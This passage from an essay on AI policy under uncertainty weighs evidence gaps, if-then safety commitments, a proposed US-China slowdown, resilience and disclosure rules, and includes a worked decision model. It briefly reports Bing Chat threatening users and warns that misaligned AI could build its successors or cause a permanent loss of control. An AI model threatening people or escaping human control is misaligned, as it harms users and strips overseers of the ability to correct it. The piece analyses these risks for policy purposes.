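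*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how evidence can arrive late through the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would survive nine flights about 5% of the time. The evidence on AI is also skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

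The objection is that if a lack of evidence is a reason to worry, nothing can count against the worry. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Many AI risks also produce smaller incidents first. The break-in at Hugging Face, though not a catastrophe, helped persuade OpenAI to pause part of its training. The claim that a lack of evidence is a reason to worry is therefore strongest for dangers whose first visible failure could be very large.

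Companies have also used demands for evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for proof with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress opposing action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but an argument for waiting can be sound even when it comes from a company that would benefit.

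Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. But rapid change also makes early rules obsolete. Rules triggered by training compute, for example, can miss the gains from reasoning models, and a government that had waited might have chosen a better criterion.

There may also be more time to act than benchmark charts suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations than on AI capabilities. This is plausible for job losses, which require employers to reorganise work, but less so for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs nobody's approval. Organisations also sometimes adopt AI quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral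 to critical infrastructure in the US, and that adoption is happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing.

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But delay can do irreversible harm too. If AI could bring forward a cure by a year, some patients would die because of a year's pause. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues more generally that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. Supporters of early action can reply that human extinction would end every future benefit, while a delay only postpones most of them. That reply matters only if the chance of extinction is more than negligible, and people disagree about whether it is.

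The claim that governments can reverse early measures is probably the weakest. Rules become entrenched much as technologies do, because officials build careers on enforcing them and compliance costs may protect large companies from smaller rivals. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation tends to expand, but answer that new information leads to stricter rules only if it persuades policymakers. This answer works well for the reporting duties they propose but less well for a ban, because a ban prevents people from seeing the benefits they are missing, so the evidence for repeal may never appear. An expiry date helps by forcing legislators to vote if they want to keep a rule, though they may renew it out of habit.

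### Commitments tied to thresholds

One response is to decide now what to do if a model proves dangerous, as developers do in the if-then commitments of their safety frameworks. People who disagree about whether or when a dangerous model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. A company that expects no danger gives up little by promising to act if that expectation proves wrong.

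These commitments depend on tests more than on forecasts, so they fail if testers underestimate the model. They also cover only dangers that somebody thought to define. They still require some forecasting, because precautions take time. If a company needs 18 months to secure its weights against a foreign government, it has to start 18 months before it has a model worth stealing.

### A deliberate slowdown

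The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants governments to slow AI development before the most dangerous models exist. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe their plan in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the US and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Besides a pause, the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls for all AI research to be made public and for dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier, so that no company or country controls the technology alone. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Kokotajlo's argument that superintelligence is probably only a few years away, that none of the default paths to it is safe, and that a verified deal between the US and China is the "least bad plan" he knows of.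 He told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and he still expects rapid growth under the plan, with GDP potentially doubling every year.

In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to ensure that an AI that outperforms human researchers shares the companies' aims, and that using a misaligned AI to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, which weakens the case for racing to stay ahead.

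Supporters of a slowdown acknowledge its drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that a deal would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that a race would be worse. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can provide valuable time. They object to making it the main defence because that assumes capability alone will determine what happens to society, an assumption they say many AI executives share.

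The case for a slowdown also depends heavily on when superintelligence is expected. If it would not have arrived before 2050 anyway, a decade of inspections would add little safety. If it is very close, governments may not have time to negotiate. In the July scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do not act, but by November the group expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

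### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without being a separate species.

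They also want to reform institutions so that people get the benefits of AI sooner. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they ask whether trials could be faster, rather than concluding that AI will make little difference to medicine.

Resilience is a society's ability to resist shocks, absorb them, recover and adapt. Bengio and colleagues' examples include strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for unfamiliar threats. One American programme, TRACTOR, is developing ways to translate old software from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws. Removing these flaws would be useful whether attackers use frontier models or no AI.

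Protecting one system is not always enough, because systems depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work.

There is little evidence about which measures work, since most are new or have not been evaluated systematically. No single company has much reason to pay for them, because the benefits are spread across society. The UK's AISI has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. Some defensive tools also help attackers. For example, criminals can use the same programs as engineers to find security flaws.

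### Disclosure and outside access

Casper and colleagues argue that governments should pass rules designed to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule such as a ban, but it strengthens the case for process rules that produce information.

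Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. They compared six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments.

Mandatory records would also change companies' incentives. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If every developer had to keep such records and courts could compare them, careless developers would be at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues argue that this would not be too burdensome, because leading developers have already promised to do many of these things.

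More information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,664 substantive public comments on US federal AI policy, cites earlier work warning of "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over regulators' decisions. Regulators therefore need their own experts. Access for outside evaluators is also of limited use if the public can't see the results, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

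Independent researchers can produce some evidence. Kapoor and colleagues plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Repeating such tests would show whether reviewers' verdicts change, but even excellent evidence would not protect people unless someone acted on it.

### When waiting is worth its price

An example with invented numbers shows when a government should wait for a better forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coming models are dangerous, and that if they are, doing nothing leads to a loss of 100. A strict rule would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 10 whether or not the models are dangerous. The average loss from doing nothing is 20, so if the government has to choose today, it should adopt the rule.

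It could also wait a year for a better forecast. Let h be the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm occurs before the forecast arrives. If the forecast is perfect, the government pays for the rule only when it is needed:

average cost of waiting = 0.2 × (100h + 10 × (1 − h)) = 2 + 18h

Waiting then has a lower average loss than acting now as long as h is below 44%. If the forecast instead detects only 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases, the average loss from waiting rises to 7.2 + 14.4h, and waiting is better only if h is below about 19%.

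| Chance of harm during the wait, if the danger is real | Act now | Wait for a perfect forecast | Wait for the imperfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 30% | 10 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

A temporary rule can be better than either choice, but such rules tend to stay in force, which can change the decision. Suppose the rule costs 3 in its first year, and dropping it then saves the remaining 7. A government that waits and acts later still pays 10, because the technology has become harder to control. With a perfect forecast, the temporary rule costs 4.4 on average and beats waiting once h exceeds 13%. But if there is a 50% chance that an unnecessary rule stays in force anyway, the average cost rises to 7.2, and waiting is better until h reaches 29%.

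A forecast is worth waiting for only if it could change what the government does. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, a reassuring result from the imperfect forecast would still leave a 6% chance of danger and an expected loss of 59, more than the rule's cost of 10. The government would adopt the rule whatever the result, so it should adopt it now. If the loss were 100 but the initial chance of danger were 1%, an alarming result would raise that chance to only 4%, too little to justify the rule.

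The rule also has to work. If it prevented only half the loss, acting now would cost 20 on average, no better than doing nothing.

### The response that depends least on forecasts

In this example, h is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how fast AI improves. The case for resilience depends least on h. Secure software and hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack are useful even if AI progress stops tomorrow, so a government can justify much of their cost without agreeing on any timeline for AI progress. Disclosure is also an inexpensive way to protect against a wrong forecast, but it only helps people decide what to do.

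Resilience still requires some judgement about the future. A government has to choose which systems to strengthen first, and a ten-year programme to protect the power grid won't help much against an attack in 2027.

A government that relies on resilience accepts that some attacks and accidents will happen and tries to limit the damage, so some people will suffer harm that a successful slowdown or a well-placed threshold would have prevented. Resilience also offers little protection against a disaster from which society can't recover, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. Kapoor and colleagues don't propose relying on resilience alone, and anyone who thinks such a disaster is reasonably likely has good reason to want limits on development as well.
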